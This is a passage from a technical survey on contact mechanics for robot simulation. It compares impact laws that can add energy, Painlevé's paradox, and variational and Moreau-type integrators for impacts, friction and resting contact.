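With 16 sides, the false grip from the pinch shrinks to 2%, less than the uncertainty in most measured friction coefficients, but the friction on a sliding object can still point 11° away from the direction opposite to its motion. The version with fixed directions has K + 2 unknowns per contact, so a robot hand with 20 contacts needs 120 unknowns with four sides and 360 with 16. *Differential-Algebraic Equations and Beyond* warns that fine pyramids make the LCP very large.

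A PGS solver can avoid the pyramid by shortening the vector λ_T to the length μλ_N instead of cutting off λ_x and λ_y separately, which requires computing a square root. The solver in Simple does this, according to Beker and colleagues. The fixed points of this scheme satisfy the exact law, but it has fewer convergence guarantees than PGS on the relaxed law. The pyramid is therefore essential mainly for pivoting methods, which need a linear problem.

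More sweeps reduce overlap and update the friction limits, but they only solve the chosen law more exactly, so a pyramid with a 41% error at its corners keeps that error. The number of sweeps needed in the two-block stack also grows in proportion to the mass ratio, reaching 463 at a ratio of 100. Beyond a certain ratio, a method that handles all contacts together takes less computation. Adding pyramid sides or sweeps does not determine how hard the locked fingers squeeze, because the contact law does not fix that force. The modeler has to specify it, for instance through a measured stiffness.

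## Impact laws that can add energy even when solved exactly

A collision can add energy to a simulation even without numerical error. An impact law sets how strongly two bodies rebound, and some laws, combined with friction, produce a rebound with more energy than the bodies had before the collision. The exact contact law discussed earlier avoids this only because it leaves out restitution.

With c⁻ and c⁺ for the contact velocities just before and after an instantaneous impact, the energy balance of a contact step becomes

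KE⁺ − KE⁻ = ½λᵀ(c⁻ + c⁺).

Each impulse does work equal to its size times the average of the relative contact velocities, measured along the impulse, just before and just after the impact. Glocker (2012), in *Energetic consistency conditions for standard impacts Part I*, uses this formula to work out when an impact law can add energy.

### Three definitions of restitution

During an impact the surfaces first press together (compression) and then push apart (restitution). The three common laws define the restitution coefficient e by comparing different quantities:

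- Newton's law, c_N⁺ = −e c_N⁻, compares normal velocities.
- Poisson's law compares normal impulses: the impulse during restitution is e times the impulse during compression.
- Stronge's law compares work: the normal force returns e² times the energy it absorbed during compression.

The laws predict the same rebound if every unit of normal impulse changes the normal velocity by the same amount, as in a frictionless impact at one contact. With friction, that amount can change partway through the impact, and the laws then predict different rebounds.

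Newton's law is the easiest to program because it needs only the velocities before and after impact. A simulator can add e c_N⁻ to the normal velocity in the Signorini condition and leave the rest of the solver unchanged. *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops* (2025) combines Newton's law with Coulomb friction in this way. *The nonsmooth dynamics framework for the analysis and simulation of multi-body systems* (Acary, 2019) presents Moreau's version for time-stepping.

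### The double pendulum

The best-known energy gain appears in a 1985 textbook by Thomas Kane and David Levinson. Two uniform rods, each 2 m long with a mass of 3 kg, hang end to end from a hinge, at 20° and 30° to the vertical. The lower tip hits a rough floor, moving down at 0.268 m/s and left at 0.534 m/s. The pendulum has 0.278 J of kinetic energy.

Glocker solved this impact with Newton's law and Coulomb friction and confirmed the textbook's results. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the energy rises to 0.442 J, a gain of 59%. With e = 0.7, it rises to 0.767 J, nearly three times the initial value.

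The pendulum gains energy because the normal impulse also pushes its tip to the right, changing the tip's sideways velocity by 0.507 m/s per newton-second. With e = 0.5 the normal impulse is 3.41 N·s, which alone would leave the tip sliding right at 1.19 m/s. Stopping it takes a leftward friction impulse of 1.47 N·s. But the tip was moving left when it landed, so in the energy balance this friction impulse acts in the direction of the initial slip and adds 0.392 J, more than the 0.229 J that the normal impulse removes.

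An impact at a single contact cannot add energy if the tip keeps sliding in one direction. Friction opposes the slip both before and after the impact, so its term in the energy balance is negative, and the normal term equals ½λ_N(1 − e)c_N⁻, which is never positive. *Mechanical systems subjected to generalized nonholonomic constraints* likewise notes that Newton's law adds energy only when the slip stops or reverses during the collision.

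### Following the slip through the impact

The calculation above sets the friction impulse from the final slip alone. A more careful method, named after Edward Routh, tracks the slip as the normal impulse builds up and makes friction oppose it at each moment.

In the pendulum, the tip then slides left until the normal impulse reaches 0.58 N·s, when it is already leaving the floor at 0.077 m/s. Friction with μ = 0.5 is too weak to hold the tip, so it starts to slide right. Before the reversal, each newton-second of normal impulse raised the normal velocity by 0.590 m/s. Afterwards friction pushes the other way, and each newton-second adds only 0.083 m/s. Under Newton's law the tip must still rebound at 0.134 m/s, so the floor has to keep pushing until the tip reaches that speed.

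The table compares the laws for μ = 0.5 and an energy of 0.278 J before the impact. The 0.442 J value is Glocker's result, and the other values are hand calculations from his data.

| Impact law | Energy after, e = 0.5 | Energy after, e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, friction set by the final slip | 0.442 J | 0.827 J |
| Newton, friction follows the slip | 0.205 J | 0.317 J |
| Poisson, friction follows the slip | 0.152 J | 0.163 J |
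| Stronge, friction follows the slip | 0.154 J | 0.175 J |

Following the slip removes the energy gain at e = 0.5 but not at e = 0.8. Even at e = 0.5, the normal force returns 0.078 J after absorbing only 0.061 J, but friction losses offset the surplus. This agrees with Glocker (2013). *Energetic consistency conditions for standard impacts Part II* states that Routh's method resolves some but not all of the inconsistencies in Kane's example. Glocker's first paper describes the error in the friction impulse as related to the energy gain but not the cause of it.

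He demonstrates the underlying cause with a frictionless mechanism. Two bodies of mass m are on a line, joined by a one-way clutch that lets them move apart but not together. One body moves at speed v towards a wall and the other is at rest behind it. With e = 1, Newton's law sends the first body back at speed v. The clutch forces the second body to move at v too, so the kinetic energy doubles.

Without the second body, the wall would supply an impulse of 2mv, but here it has to supply 3mv. Newton's law fixes the rebound speed, and the impulse is whatever is needed to reach it, even if the impacting body has to drag another body along. Under Poisson's law with e = 1, the wall supplies mv during compression and mv during restitution. The two bodies leave together at v/2, with half the original energy.

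### Conditions that rule out an energy gain

Newton's law cannot add energy if all contacts are frictionless and every e lies between 0 and 1. Each contact that pushes then changes the energy by ½λ_N(1 − e)c_N⁻, which cannot be positive if the surfaces were approaching or at rest relative to each other. Glocker proves that the law also cannot add energy with friction if e is zero everywhere, or if every normal and tangential direction has the same coefficient.

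A positive tangential coefficient of restitution makes the slip reverse, as when a very elastic rubber ball thrown under a table bounces back out. *Frictional Impacts in Multibody Systems* (Aghili, 2021) reports that hard materials such as steel and glass show little of this reversal. Simulators of hard objects therefore usually set the normal coefficient e above zero and the tangential one to zero, and this mismatch can add energy.

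Small coefficients are safe too. If e_max is the largest coefficient and none is negative, Glocker's condition is

2e_max/(1 + e_max) ≤ g_min/g_max,

where g_min and g_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of G. For the pendulum the ratio on the right is 0.0129, so the guarantee ends at e = 0.0065. This condition is very cautious because it covers every possible approach velocity. Aghili gives a bound for sticking impacts that uses the actual velocity, and for this landing it allows e up to about 0.40. However, that bound changes with the pose and the motion, so a simulator would have to recompute it at each impact.

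Poisson's law is guaranteed not to add energy in a wider range of systems. Glocker proves this for frictionless systems and for systems with one frictional contact. With more than one frictional contact, the law can add energy, and he constructs an example in which all contacts switch from compression to restitution together. Aghili warns that Poisson's law may increase kinetic energy, while Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, say that its energetic consistency can be proved. The number of contacts explains this apparent disagreement, because Champneys and Várkonyi are mainly concerned with single contacts.

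Stronge's law cannot add energy if e is at most 1 and friction always opposes the current slip, because the normal force then returns no more energy than it absorbed and friction only removes energy. With several contacts, forbidding a gain at each one may be too strict. Glocker argues that one contact should be allowed to gain energy if another loses at least as much, because energy can travel through the mechanism between them. In 2013 he found no publication that applied Stronge's law to several frictional contacts, though the book chapter *Generalized Impact Laws and Multiple Impacts* describes a model with an energetic coefficient at each contact.

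Wang, Su and Li (2025) claim in *Resolving Kane's Puzzle in Oblique Collisions of Rigid Bodies* that all earlier repairs failed, and they propose a new formula for the friction impulse. They derive it for a sphere hitting a fixed plane, where a normal impulse does not change the slip. The energy gain they remove comes from an older assumption that friction always delivers its full impulse μλ_N, even after the slip has stopped. A Coulomb friction law that allows sticking already avoids that gain. Their result therefore has little bearing on the pendulum, where the normal impulse causes the reversal.

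### Several impacts at once

When several collisions happen at once, even a law that conserves energy may not determine the outcome. In Newton's cradle, the standard example, a ball moving at speed v hits two equal balls that are at rest and touching, with e = 1. If the simulator resolves one collision at a time, the first ball stops, the second passes on its velocity, and the third leaves at v. If it applies Newton's impact law to both contacts together, the first ball bounces back at v/3 and the other two leave together at 2v/3. Both outcomes conserve momentum and energy, but a real cradle behaves much more like the first.

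Resolving collisions one at a time is not a general solution, because the result can depend on the order. Suppose a uniform rectangular block, four times as tall as it is wide, lands flat on two frictionless corners at speed u with e = 1. If the simulator resolves the left corner first, that corner rebounds at u. The same impulse makes the right corner rebound at 0.4u, so the right corner needs no impulse and the block rotates clockwise as it rises. Resolving the right corner first makes the block rotate counterclockwise. If the simulator resolves both corners together, the block rebounds at u without rotating. All three results have the same energy, so checking energy does not reveal the difference.

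Kaufman and Pai call this effect ordering bias and warn that treating contacts individually can also cause instability. Resolving contacts together removes the dependence on order and keeps the symmetry of the falling block, but it gives the wrong result for the cradle. In a real cradle, the outcome depends on how compression travels through the balls, which a rigid model leaves out. A modeler can build some of that information into the impact law. *A maximal monotone impact law for the 3-ball Newton's cradle* (2017) proposes a law for this one system, and Glocker shows that Poisson's law can partly reproduce such effects.

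### Painlevé's paradox

Rigid contact with friction can also fail without any collision. In the 1890s Paul Painlevé noticed that the equations for a body sliding on a rough surface sometimes have no solution and sometimes have more than one. The usual example is a uniform rod whose lower end slides along the floor at an angle θ, in the direction in which the rod leans down to the floor. Champneys and Várkonyi write the upward acceleration of that end as

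a_N = b + p f_N/m, with p = 1 + 3cos²θ − 3μ sin θ cos θ,

where b is its acceleration without contact, f_N the normal force and m the rod's mass. The last term in p describes how friction turns the rod and drives its end into the floor.

Normally p is positive, so an upward force pushes the end up. If p is negative, an upward force pushes it down. When b is also negative, the end would sink into the floor without a contact force, and any contact force makes it sink faster, so the sliding rod has no valid motion. When b is positive, the end can either lift off with no contact force or stay on the floor with f_N = −mb/p, and the equations do not determine which happens.

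For a uniform rod, p can be negative only if μ exceeds 4/3, which is higher than the value for most materials. Other mechanisms have lower thresholds. For Kane's pendulum with its tip sliding right, p corresponds to the 0.083 m/s per newton-second found above, which becomes negative once μ exceeds 0.66. Champneys and Várkonyi report that researchers have traced the hopping of finger-like robot manipulators on rough surfaces to this paradox.

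An impulse-based simulator can find a solution even when none exists with finite forces. A large enough impulse stops the sliding end within one step. Once the end sticks, friction no longer has to equal μ times the normal impulse, and the floor can hold it up. David Stewart proved that suitable time-stepping schemes always have a solution and that a valid motion still exists as the step length goes to zero. His proof does not show that this motion is unique. Where several motions are possible, the result may depend on the solver's starting guess, as it did for the block between locked fingers.

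Adding a very stiff contact spring to the rigid model settles most of these cases. For planar motion with one contact, Champneys and Várkonyi identify two situations that remain ambiguous. In dynamic jam, b and p reach zero together. In reverse chatter, a resting contact begins to bounce in a growing series of impacts.

### Consequences for the integrator

An integrator takes the velocity jump at an impact from the impact law. A variational integrator might follow the pendulum's free swing with a small, bounded energy error, but Newton's impact law with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 would still add 0.163 J at this landing. Neither a shorter time step nor a more accurate contact solver would reduce that amount.

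Work on variational integrators for impact often starts with a case in which the three laws agree. *Lie Group Variational Collision Integrators for a Class of Hybrid Systems* (Tran and Leok, 2023), for example, considers perfectly elastic, frictionless impacts at one contact point. Adding friction and partial restitution to such an integrator requires choosing an impact law, and the integrator inherits that law's energy behaviour.

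## Variational integrators for frictionless elastic impact

In a perfectly elastic, frictionless impact at one contact, the bodies separate as fast as they approached and their energy stays the same, so there is no impact law to choose. An integrator can still get even this simple case wrong, as the midpoint rule did when it quadrupled a particle's energy. *Nonsmooth Lagrangian mechanics and variational collision integrators* (Fetecau, Marsden and colleagues, 2003) derives the bounce from the same principle of stationary action that governs the motion between impacts.

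### The impact time as an unknown

The derivation starts with a continuous path that touches a surface φ(q) = 0 once between two fixed endpoints. The usual principle of stationary action compares this path with others whose positions differ slightly, and the extended principle also varies the time of impact. Because the impact point can move only along the surface, stationarity with respect to it leaves the momentum along the surface unchanged but allows the normal momentum to jump. Stationarity with respect to the impact time makes the energy the same before and after impact.

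For the discrete version, let L_d(q₀, q₁, h) approximate the action of a motion from q₀ to q₁ that takes time h. The discrete action of a smooth motion is a sum of such terms, all with h = Δt. Write D₁, D₂ and D₃ for the derivatives with respect to the three arguments. The momentum is −D₁L_d at the start of the motion and D₂L_d at its end, and

E_d = −D₃L_d

is the discrete energy. For a free mass, E_d is simply the kinetic energy ½m((q₁ − q₀)/h)².

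The integrator begins each step as if there were no surface. If the new position has φ > 0, it keeps the step. Otherwise it discards the step and assumes an impact at an unknown position q̃, an unknown time τ after the step began. Two terms then replace one in the action:

L_d(q_k, q̃, τ) + L_d(q̃, q_{k+1}, Δt − τ).

Stationarity with respect to q_k, together with the requirement that the impact point lies on the surface, determines q̃ and τ:

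D₂L_d(q_{k−1}, q_k, Δt) + D₁L_d(q_k, q̃, τ) = 0,
φ(q̃) = 0.

Stationarity with respect to q̃ and τ then determines the position at the end of the step and the impulse λ:

D₂L_d(q_k, q̃, τ) + D₁L_d(q̃, q_{k+1}, Δt − τ) + λ∇φ(q̃) = 0,
E_d(q_k, q̃, τ) = E_d(q̃, q_{k+1}, Δt − τ).

The first of these equations preserves the tangential momentum through the impact, because the impulse acts only along the normal ∇φ. The second preserves the discrete energy. The integrator then returns to full time steps.

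### A free mass and a falling ball

Suppose a free mass approaches a wall at speed u and begins the step at a distance s from it. The first pair of equations gives q̃ = 0 and τ = s/u. If the mass ends the step at a distance r from the wall, equal discrete energies require

r/(Δt − τ) = u.

The mass leaves at speed u whenever in the time step the impact occurs, whereas the energy of a bounce on the coarsely resolved contact spring changed by up to 4.5% depending on the timing. The equations also have a solution with λ = 0, in which the mass passes through the wall, so the solver has to converge to the solution with λ ≠ 0.

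With gravity, the result depends slightly on timing. Take the discrete Lagrangian of the Störmer–Verlet method, which averages the potential energy at the two ends of a step:

L_d = h [ ½m((q₁ − q₀)/h)² − ½mg(q₀ + q₁) ].

Between impacts, this integrator follows the exact parabola of a falling ball and conserves its true energy. Inserting L_d into the impact equations shows that one bounce changes the true energy by

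(mg²/8) [ (Δt − τ)² − τ² ].

The energy change is zero if the ball lands in the middle of a step, positive if it lands earlier and negative if it lands later. For a 1 kg ball and a 10 ms step, it is at most 0.0012 J either way. The same ball dropped from 1 m has 9.8 J, so even a controller that timed the landing perfectly would gain only about 0.012% of that energy on the first bounce.

Fetecau and colleagues report that their method showed the stable long-term energy typical of variational integrators in numerical tests. The falling ball suggests how this can happen, because its energy gains and losses average to zero over landings at random moments. But the equations do not guarantee that they cancel, and later tests on a double pendulum gave a less favourable result.

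### True, discrete or modified energy

A program can locate the impact in the same way but conserve a different energy there. One alternative is the true energy H, evaluated just before and just after the impact. Another is the modified energy that the integrator nearly conserves between impacts. Murphey, Pekarek and Seghete, in *Variational Methods for Contact Mechanics*, compared all three energies on a double pendulum that swings against a vertical wall. The table combines their results for that pendulum with their general assessment.

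| | True energy | Discrete energy (Fetecau and colleagues) | Modified energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy over many impacts | drifts | drifts | stays bounded |
| One symplectic structure through impacts | no | yes | sometimes |
| Trajectory error | largest | middle | smallest |
| Error shrinks regularly as Δt² | yes | no | yes |
| Impacts in quick succession | handles well | handles badly | handles well |
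| Work per impact | low | medium | medium to high |

The ranking by trajectory error comes from one simulation, and Murphey and colleagues caution that the true-energy variant may have come last partly because of its initial condition. The drift is easier to explain. Pekarek and Murphey (2014), in *Discrete Lagrangian Mechanics for Nonseparable Nonsmooth Systems*, show a double pendulum whose energy oscillates only slightly in free motion but jumps by more than 5% at a single impact, even though the impact rule conserves the true energy exactly.

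Two masses joined by a spring and bouncing upright on the floor, the system whose energy blew up in Kaufman and Pai's test, show where such a jump comes from. For two unit masses with velocities v₁ and v₂ and a spring of stiffness k, the Störmer–Verlet method nearly conserves

H + Δt² k(v₁ − v₂)²/12 + terms that depend only on position.

When the lower mass hits the floor, v₂ changes sign. An impact rule that conserves H therefore changes the modified energy by Δt²k v₁v₂/3, where v₁ and v₂ are now the velocities just before impact. With Kaufman and Pai's values, k = 10 and Δt = 0.1, and both masses falling at 3 m/s, the modified energy rises by 0.3 J, compared with a kinetic energy of 9 J. If the upper mass is moving upwards, the modified energy falls instead. The integrator then keeps the new value until the next impact. A bouncing ball is a poor test for this error because the velocity-dependent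 term is zero for a single falling ball, so conserving H is exact.

A new rebound formula is not enough to conserve the modified energy at impact, because the steps to and from the impact are shorter than Δt and each step length has its own modified energy. Stephen Bond and Benedict Leimkuhler's 2007 method therefore truncates the series for the full step's modified energy after a few terms and uses a more accurate integrator to follow that energy to the surface and away from it. Their method required the Störmer–Verlet integrator and a mass matrix that does not change with the pose. Pekarek and Murphey extended it to all variational integrators and to changing mass matrices, which most robots have in joint coordinates.

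They then simulated a pendulum hanging from a cart that slides on a vertical track and bounces at the bottom, using 51 starting states, 5-second runs, and time steps of 0.032 and 0.01 s. Two modified-energy schemes, based on different versions of Störmer–Verlet, both kept their modified energy steady, but only one was clearly more accurate than the alternatives. The other had trajectory errors similar to those of the schemes that conserve true or discrete energy. The choice of integrator between impacts apparently affected accuracy more than the choice of impact rule. The discrete-energy scheme's errors changed abruptly from one starting state to the next, most visibly at the longer step, and these changes coincided with changes in how the impact divided the step.

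### What it costs to locate every impact

All three variants solve an equation for the impact time τ, and a small error in τ carries over into the rest of the motion. Pekarek and Murphey recommend computing the partial steps several orders more accurately than the full ones. They search for the impact time only when a full trial step ends inside the surface. This saves time but misses impacts in which a body clips a corner and comes out again within one step.

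The search also assumes that impacts are rare. A collision integrator cannot represent a block resting on the floor, so it must treat the block as making tiny elastic bounces. At a landing speed of 1 mm/s, the block would hit the floor about 4,900 times per second, and this rate grows without limit as the speed approaches zero. A ball whose bounces die out in a finite time would also halt the simulation, as in other event-driven schemes.

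The discrete-energy scheme is also unreliable when more than one impact falls within a step, according to Murphey and colleagues. The energy formula for the falling ball indicates why. If the 1 kg block lands at 1 mm/s just after a 10 ms step begins, equal discrete energies make it leave at 4.9 cm/s. The equations allow for only one impact in the step, so the block must leave fast enough to stay off the floor until the step ends. In reality it would bounce about 49 times in that time.

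Sliding contact can also destabilize these integrators. Kaufman and Pai applied a collision integrator to two masses joined by a spring and sliding around a circular wall. The integrator replaced the sliding with small bounces, which grew until the simulation became unstable.

### Kaufman and Pai's criticism

Because it is derived variationally, the discrete-energy scheme is exactly symplectic through impacts. But Kaufman and Pai, following Bond and Leimkuhler, point out that the resulting program is just a standard collision integrator that preserves a discrete energy at each reflection. Like every integrator that shortens its steps to land on impacts, it therefore lacks the long-term energy bound.

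The two claims are compatible because this symplectic structure includes time and energy as an extra pair of coordinates alongside position and momentum. An integrator can preserve the structure when the step length changes, but the energy bound no longer holds.

Kaufman and Pai's longest experiments are only indirect evidence against the scheme of Fetecau and colleagues, because their collision integrators conserved other energies. In the bouncing-mass experiments, the energy blew up after 546 seconds with a rule that conserves the true energy, and after 713 seconds with a rule that conserves the modified energy of Störmer–Verlet to second order. The second run is not evidence against Bond and Leimkuhler's full method, because it left out the more accurate steps to and from each impact. Kaufman and Pai argue that when nearly every step contains a contact, including those steps amounts to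 using an integrator that needs more computation throughout. The drift of the double pendulum is more direct evidence, because the discrete-energy scheme of Fetecau and colleagues was one of the three tested.

### Folding the wall away

A projection can remove the wall and so keep the time step fixed. For a flat wall at q = 0, the real position is q = |z|, where z is an unrestricted coordinate that can pass through zero. A straight path in z then appears as an elastic bounce in q. An ordinary variational integrator can compute z in full steps without searching for impacts, and a free mass keeps its speed exactly.

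Forces cause errors in this simple version. Gravity's potential becomes mg|z|, whose kink at the wall again violates the smoothness condition behind the energy bound. In a Störmer–Verlet step that crosses z = 0, the forces at the two ends cancel, so the speed does not change. If the ball starts that step at height s and ends it at height r, its energy changes by mg(r − s). For the 1 kg ball dropped from 1 m, with a 10 ms step, the change can reach about 0.43 J in either direction, or 4.4%, which is about 360 times the largest error of the scheme that locates the impact. A projection can avoid this error by placing the crossing exactly on the wall, but then the impact time is again an unknown. A curved surface also needs a more complicated projection than an absolute value.

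### Reflecting before the impact

Kaufman and Pai keep the fixed step in a different way. They add a penalty to the discrete action that is zero for permitted positions and infinite for overlapping ones, and only then make the action stationary. For a single contact the result is

D₂L_d(q_{k−1}, q_k) + D₁L_d(q_k, q_{k+1}) + λ∇φ(q_k) = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and φ(q_{k+1}) ≥ 0.

The position at the start of the step sets the direction of the contact impulse, but the impulse has to prevent overlap at the end of the step. These conditions do not fix the impulse's size, so Kaufman and Pai can treat impacts and continuous contact differently. In the methods they proved unable to conserve energy, the contact condition determined the impulse completely.

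To handle impacts, the program predicts where a full step would end. If that position is inside the surface, the program reverses the normal velocity at the current position, before the body reaches the surface, and then takes the full step. It therefore never divides a step or solves for the impact time.

The bodies therefore turn back too early. Suppose the free mass starts a step at a distance s from the wall and would hit it during that step. It should end the step at uΔt − s from the wall but ends at uΔt + s. At 1 m/s with a 10 ms step, the mass can turn around up to 1 cm before the wall. Kaufman and Pai accept this error in the shape of the boundary to keep the steps regular. The error matters most in narrow spaces. Their algorithm makes its prediction before the reflection and does not repeat it afterwards, so with the same time step, a mass moving at 1 m/s in a gap 5 mm wide would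 end its rebound beyond the opposite wall.

With the same step of 0.1 s, the energy of the two bouncing masses stayed within fixed bounds for a million steps (100,000 s). A rule that conserves the second-order modified energy at each reflection narrowed these bounds only slightly.

The fixed step alone does not explain this success. In the 100,000-second run, the reflections conserved the true energy, so the modified energy still jumped by roughly Δt²k v₁v₂/3 at each bounce. These jumps can have either sign and evidently did not accumulate in this example. Kaufman and Pai conjecture that one can join the modified systems before and after each impact into a single piecewise system that the integrator follows. They prove that their method is symplectic while contact is smooth, but for motion with impacts, bounded energy has been observed and not proved.

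### Continuous contact

When a body is already moving along a surface, reflection is the wrong response. Kaufman and Pai then choose the impulse by complementarity,

0 ≤ λ ⊥ φ(q_{k+1}) ≥ 0,

so that the surface pushes only if the body ends the step on it. A second correction removes any normal velocity that remains at the new position. The body can slide without bouncing and can leave the surface when the forces on it point outwards.

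On the circular wall, this method conserved the angular momentum of the two masses exactly and their energy approximately for 1,000 units of time. A symplectic method that inserted the contact force at the end of each step lost much of both within 100 units. In a variation, one mass bounced while the other slid, and the new method preserved both kinds of motion.

In a test with two discs that orbit each other while bouncing, the new method preserved energy and angular momentum when it used the exact formula for the gap between the discs. With a linear approximation of the gap, it still preserved energy but not angular momentum, because the approximation does not rotate with the discs. Many robot simulators use a one-step Signorini condition that contains the same kind of linear approximation. A program that combines this condition with a variational integrator may therefore lose exact momentum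 conservation, which was one reason for choosing the integrator.

### Several impacts at once

The impact equations of Fetecau and colleagues handle one contact at a time. According to Kaufman and Pai, the 2003 paper suggests an extension to simultaneous impacts, but the extension would still divide the steps and therefore drift. Murphey and colleagues resolve simultaneous impacts in sequence. This method always gives a finite number of possible outcomes, and only one in some systems, but they had implemented it only for the true-energy rule.

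Kaufman and Pai's reflection acts on all contacts where the bodies are approaching, then checks again and repeats until no contact is approaching. If c_N holds the normal velocities at the approaching contacts and G is the Delassus matrix for them, each round solves

Gλ = −2c_N, with λ ≥ 0,

in the least-squares sense when the true energy is the one to be conserved. Every round preserves that energy.

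Applying this rule by hand to the three-ball cradle gives the familiar result. At first only the left pair is approaching, so the first ball passes its velocity to the second. Then only the right pair is approaching, and the third ball leaves at the first ball's original speed. When the tall block lands flat on two corners, both contacts are approaching from the start, so the rule reverses both velocities together and the block rises without rotating. Neither resolving contacts one at a time nor applying Newton's law to all of them together gets both cases right.

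The rule still assumes that each round of reflections is complete before the next begins. In a real chain of balls, the compressions can overlap in time.

Kaufman and Pai also simulated a five-ball cradle with two balls pulled back by 36°. The energy became stable as they reduced the time step from 0.03 to 0.01 s. The cradle's regular exchange lasted longer with each shorter step, but not indefinitely. The collision integrator and the methods with an inserted contact force did not reproduce the exchange.

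Kaufman and Pai's largest examples contain only five or six bodies, and the method may be hard to scale up. The impulse acts along the surface normal at the old position, while the no-overlap condition applies at the new one. The equations therefore do not describe the minimum of any standard optimization problem, so the fast convex solvers in robot simulators cannot solve them. Kaufman and Pai wrote custom solvers for their tests and left efficient methods for larger systems to future work.

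## Variational integrators with friction, inelastic impact and resting contact

An elastic, frictionless bounce makes the action stationary, so a variational integrator can derive it from the action alone. Most contacts in robotics involve friction or inelastic impact, as when a foot lands without bouncing, a finger holds an object, or a box slides to a stop. To simulate these, a variational integrator needs additional forces or laws that cannot be derived from an action.

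### Why stationary action is not enough

The principle of stationary action requires forces that derive from a potential, and friction has none. Capobianco and Eugster (2017), in *Time finite element based Moreau-type integrators*, therefore start from a more general statement, which they call the principle of virtual action:

∫ (δT dt + δqᵀ dF) = 0 for every small, smooth displacement δq of the path.

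T is the kinetic energy, δT is its change under the displacement, and dF contains all the forces, including instantaneous impulses. If the forces come from a potential V and the endpoints are fixed, the integral is the change in the action ∫(T − V) dt, and the principle reduces to stationary action. With friction, the principle still holds, but the integral is no longer the change in any single quantity. The principle relates an impulse to the velocity jump it causes, but a contact law is needed to determine the size of the impulse.

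Inelastic impact conflicts with stationary action for another reason. In the collision integrator of Fetecau and colleagues, requiring the action to be stationary with respect to the impact time makes the energy equal before and after the impact. An inelastic bounce loses energy, so a program must replace that energy equation with an impact law.

The program also loses symplecticity at the impact, which is correct because an inelastic impact shrinks areas in the plane of position and momentum. If a free mass hits a wall and bounces with restitution coefficient e, a patch of its starting states shrinks to e² times its original area. With e = 0, the patch collapses to a single point, with the mass at rest against the wall.

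### Moreau-type integrators

Capobianco and Eugster approximate the path by straight segments between positions q_k, with velocity

u_k = (q_{k+1} − q_k)/Δt

on each segment. The velocity can then jump only at the positions q_k. Inserting this path into the principle of virtual action and approximating the integral gives a time-stepping rule, and the approximation determines which rule. A simple rectangle rule gives Moreau's established scheme,

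M(q_k)(u_k − u_{k−1}) = Δt h(q_k, u_{k−1}) + J(q_k)ᵀλ_k,

where h collects all forces except contact. Averaging h over the velocities before and after the jump gives a second scheme, which they call symmetric because running it backwards in time gives the same scheme. The variational scheme applies the averaging at an earlier stage of the derivation, so it works with momenta:

½[M(q_k) + M(q_{k+1})] u_k − ½[M(q_{k−1}) + M(q_k)] u_{k−1} = Δt f_k + J(q_k)ᵀλ_k.

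The term f_k is the average of the remaining forces before and after the jump. Without contact, this is an ordinary variational integrator.

All three schemes then use the same contact law. It becomes active only when φ(q_k) ≤ 0, that is, when the bodies touch or already overlap:

0 ≤ λ_N ⊥ c_N⁺ + e c_N⁻ ≥ 0.

Friction obeys Coulomb's law with a circular friction cone. The normal contact law does not depend on slip speed, so sliding does not make objects lift off. A sticking contact can exert friction at zero slip, so held objects do not creep.

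Suppose a ball falls with e = 1, and let q_k be its first position below the floor. The law reverses the velocity there, so q_{k+1} equals q_{k−1}, and the ball retraces its path up to its starting height. The timing of the landing cannot add energy, although it can in the scheme that locates the impact and conserves the discrete energy. But the ball turns around up to 1 cm below the floor at 1 m/s with a 10 ms step.

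With e = 0 the ball stops at that depth and stays there, because the law only prevents the overlap from growing. There is no contact spring, so the overlap stores no energy and cannot push the ball back out. It can still give a simulated finger a grip that solid bodies would not allow.

Capobianco and Eugster compared the schemes on a 1 kg mass that hangs from a spring and swings against a frictionless vertical wall with e = 1. The time step was 1 ms. Moreau's scheme damped out the swing within about 500 seconds, leaving the mass bobbing up and down. The symmetric and variational schemes had no significant energy error, even across impacts. At the same time step, the symmetric scheme's position error was about a tenth of Moreau's. The variational scheme's error was between the two, and its order of convergence was slightly higher.

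They also simulated a toy woodpecker that rattles down a pole through several frictional contacts, and all three schemes reproduced its known motion. But the toy has a constant mass matrix and forces that do not depend on velocity, and for such systems the three schemes are identical. So the test shows that the variational scheme can handle friction, but it cannot show that the scheme does so better than Moreau's. The evidence for the variational scheme's better energy behaviour comes from one elastic, frictionless contact.

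### When energy provably cannot rise

Michel Jean's version of Moreau's scheme moves the bodies at a weighted average of their velocities at the start and end of the step, v_θ = θv⁺ + (1 − θ)v, where θ is the weight on the end velocity v⁺. It computes elastic forces from a similarly averaged position. Capobianco and Eugster note that Acary studied how much energy such schemes dissipate in linear systems.

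For a linear system, the balance takes only a few lines. Let M and the elastic stiffness matrix K be constant, with no damping and no outside forces. Multiplying the equation of motion by v_θ gives

E⁺ − E = λᵀ[θc⁺ + (1 − θ)c⁻] − (θ − ½)[(v⁺ − v)ᵀM(v⁺ − v) + (q⁺ − q)ᵀK(q⁺ − q)],

where E is the total energy and c⁻ is the contact velocity at the start of the step.

- With θ = 1 and e = 0, the first term becomes λᵀc⁺, which the exact contact law never allows to be positive. Energy cannot rise, with or without friction and for any number of contacts.
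- With θ = ½, e = 1 and no friction, the first bracket is zero at every contact that pushes, and the second term vanishes. The scheme conserves energy exactly.
- Without friction, and for contacts that are closing at the start of the step, any θ between ½ and 1/(1 + e) rules out a gain.

With θ = ½, the scheme is the midpoint rule, which quadrupled a particle's energy when the contact force had to bring the particle to a prescribed position. The rule conserves energy when the contact law acts on velocity instead, but it then allows overlap.

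The condition that contacts must be closing is a real restriction. Suppose the 1 kg block slightly overlaps the floor and is moving up at 1 cm/s, with θ = ½, e = 0 and a 10 ms step. Gravity would reverse its motion within the step, so the contact law stops it with an impulse of 0.088 N·s. The block loses 0.00005 J of kinetic energy but gains 0.00049 J of potential energy by rising 0.05 mm, so the contact has done positive work.

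The linear result also does not extend to the spring pendulum. Because the pendulum's mass matrix changes as it swings, Jean's scheme with θ = ½ and e = 1 lost energy, although less than Moreau's scheme did.

### Enforcing the gap as well as the velocity

*A nonsmooth generalized-alpha method for mechanical systems with frictional contact* (Capobianco, Harsch and colleagues, 2021) addresses the overlap. Generalized-α methods come from structural engineering, where their adjustable damping helps control fast vibrations. They are not symplectic in general, so the long-term energy bound does not apply to them. The nonsmooth version is second-order accurate when there are no impacts and, unlike event-driven schemes, can step past an infinite series of bounces.

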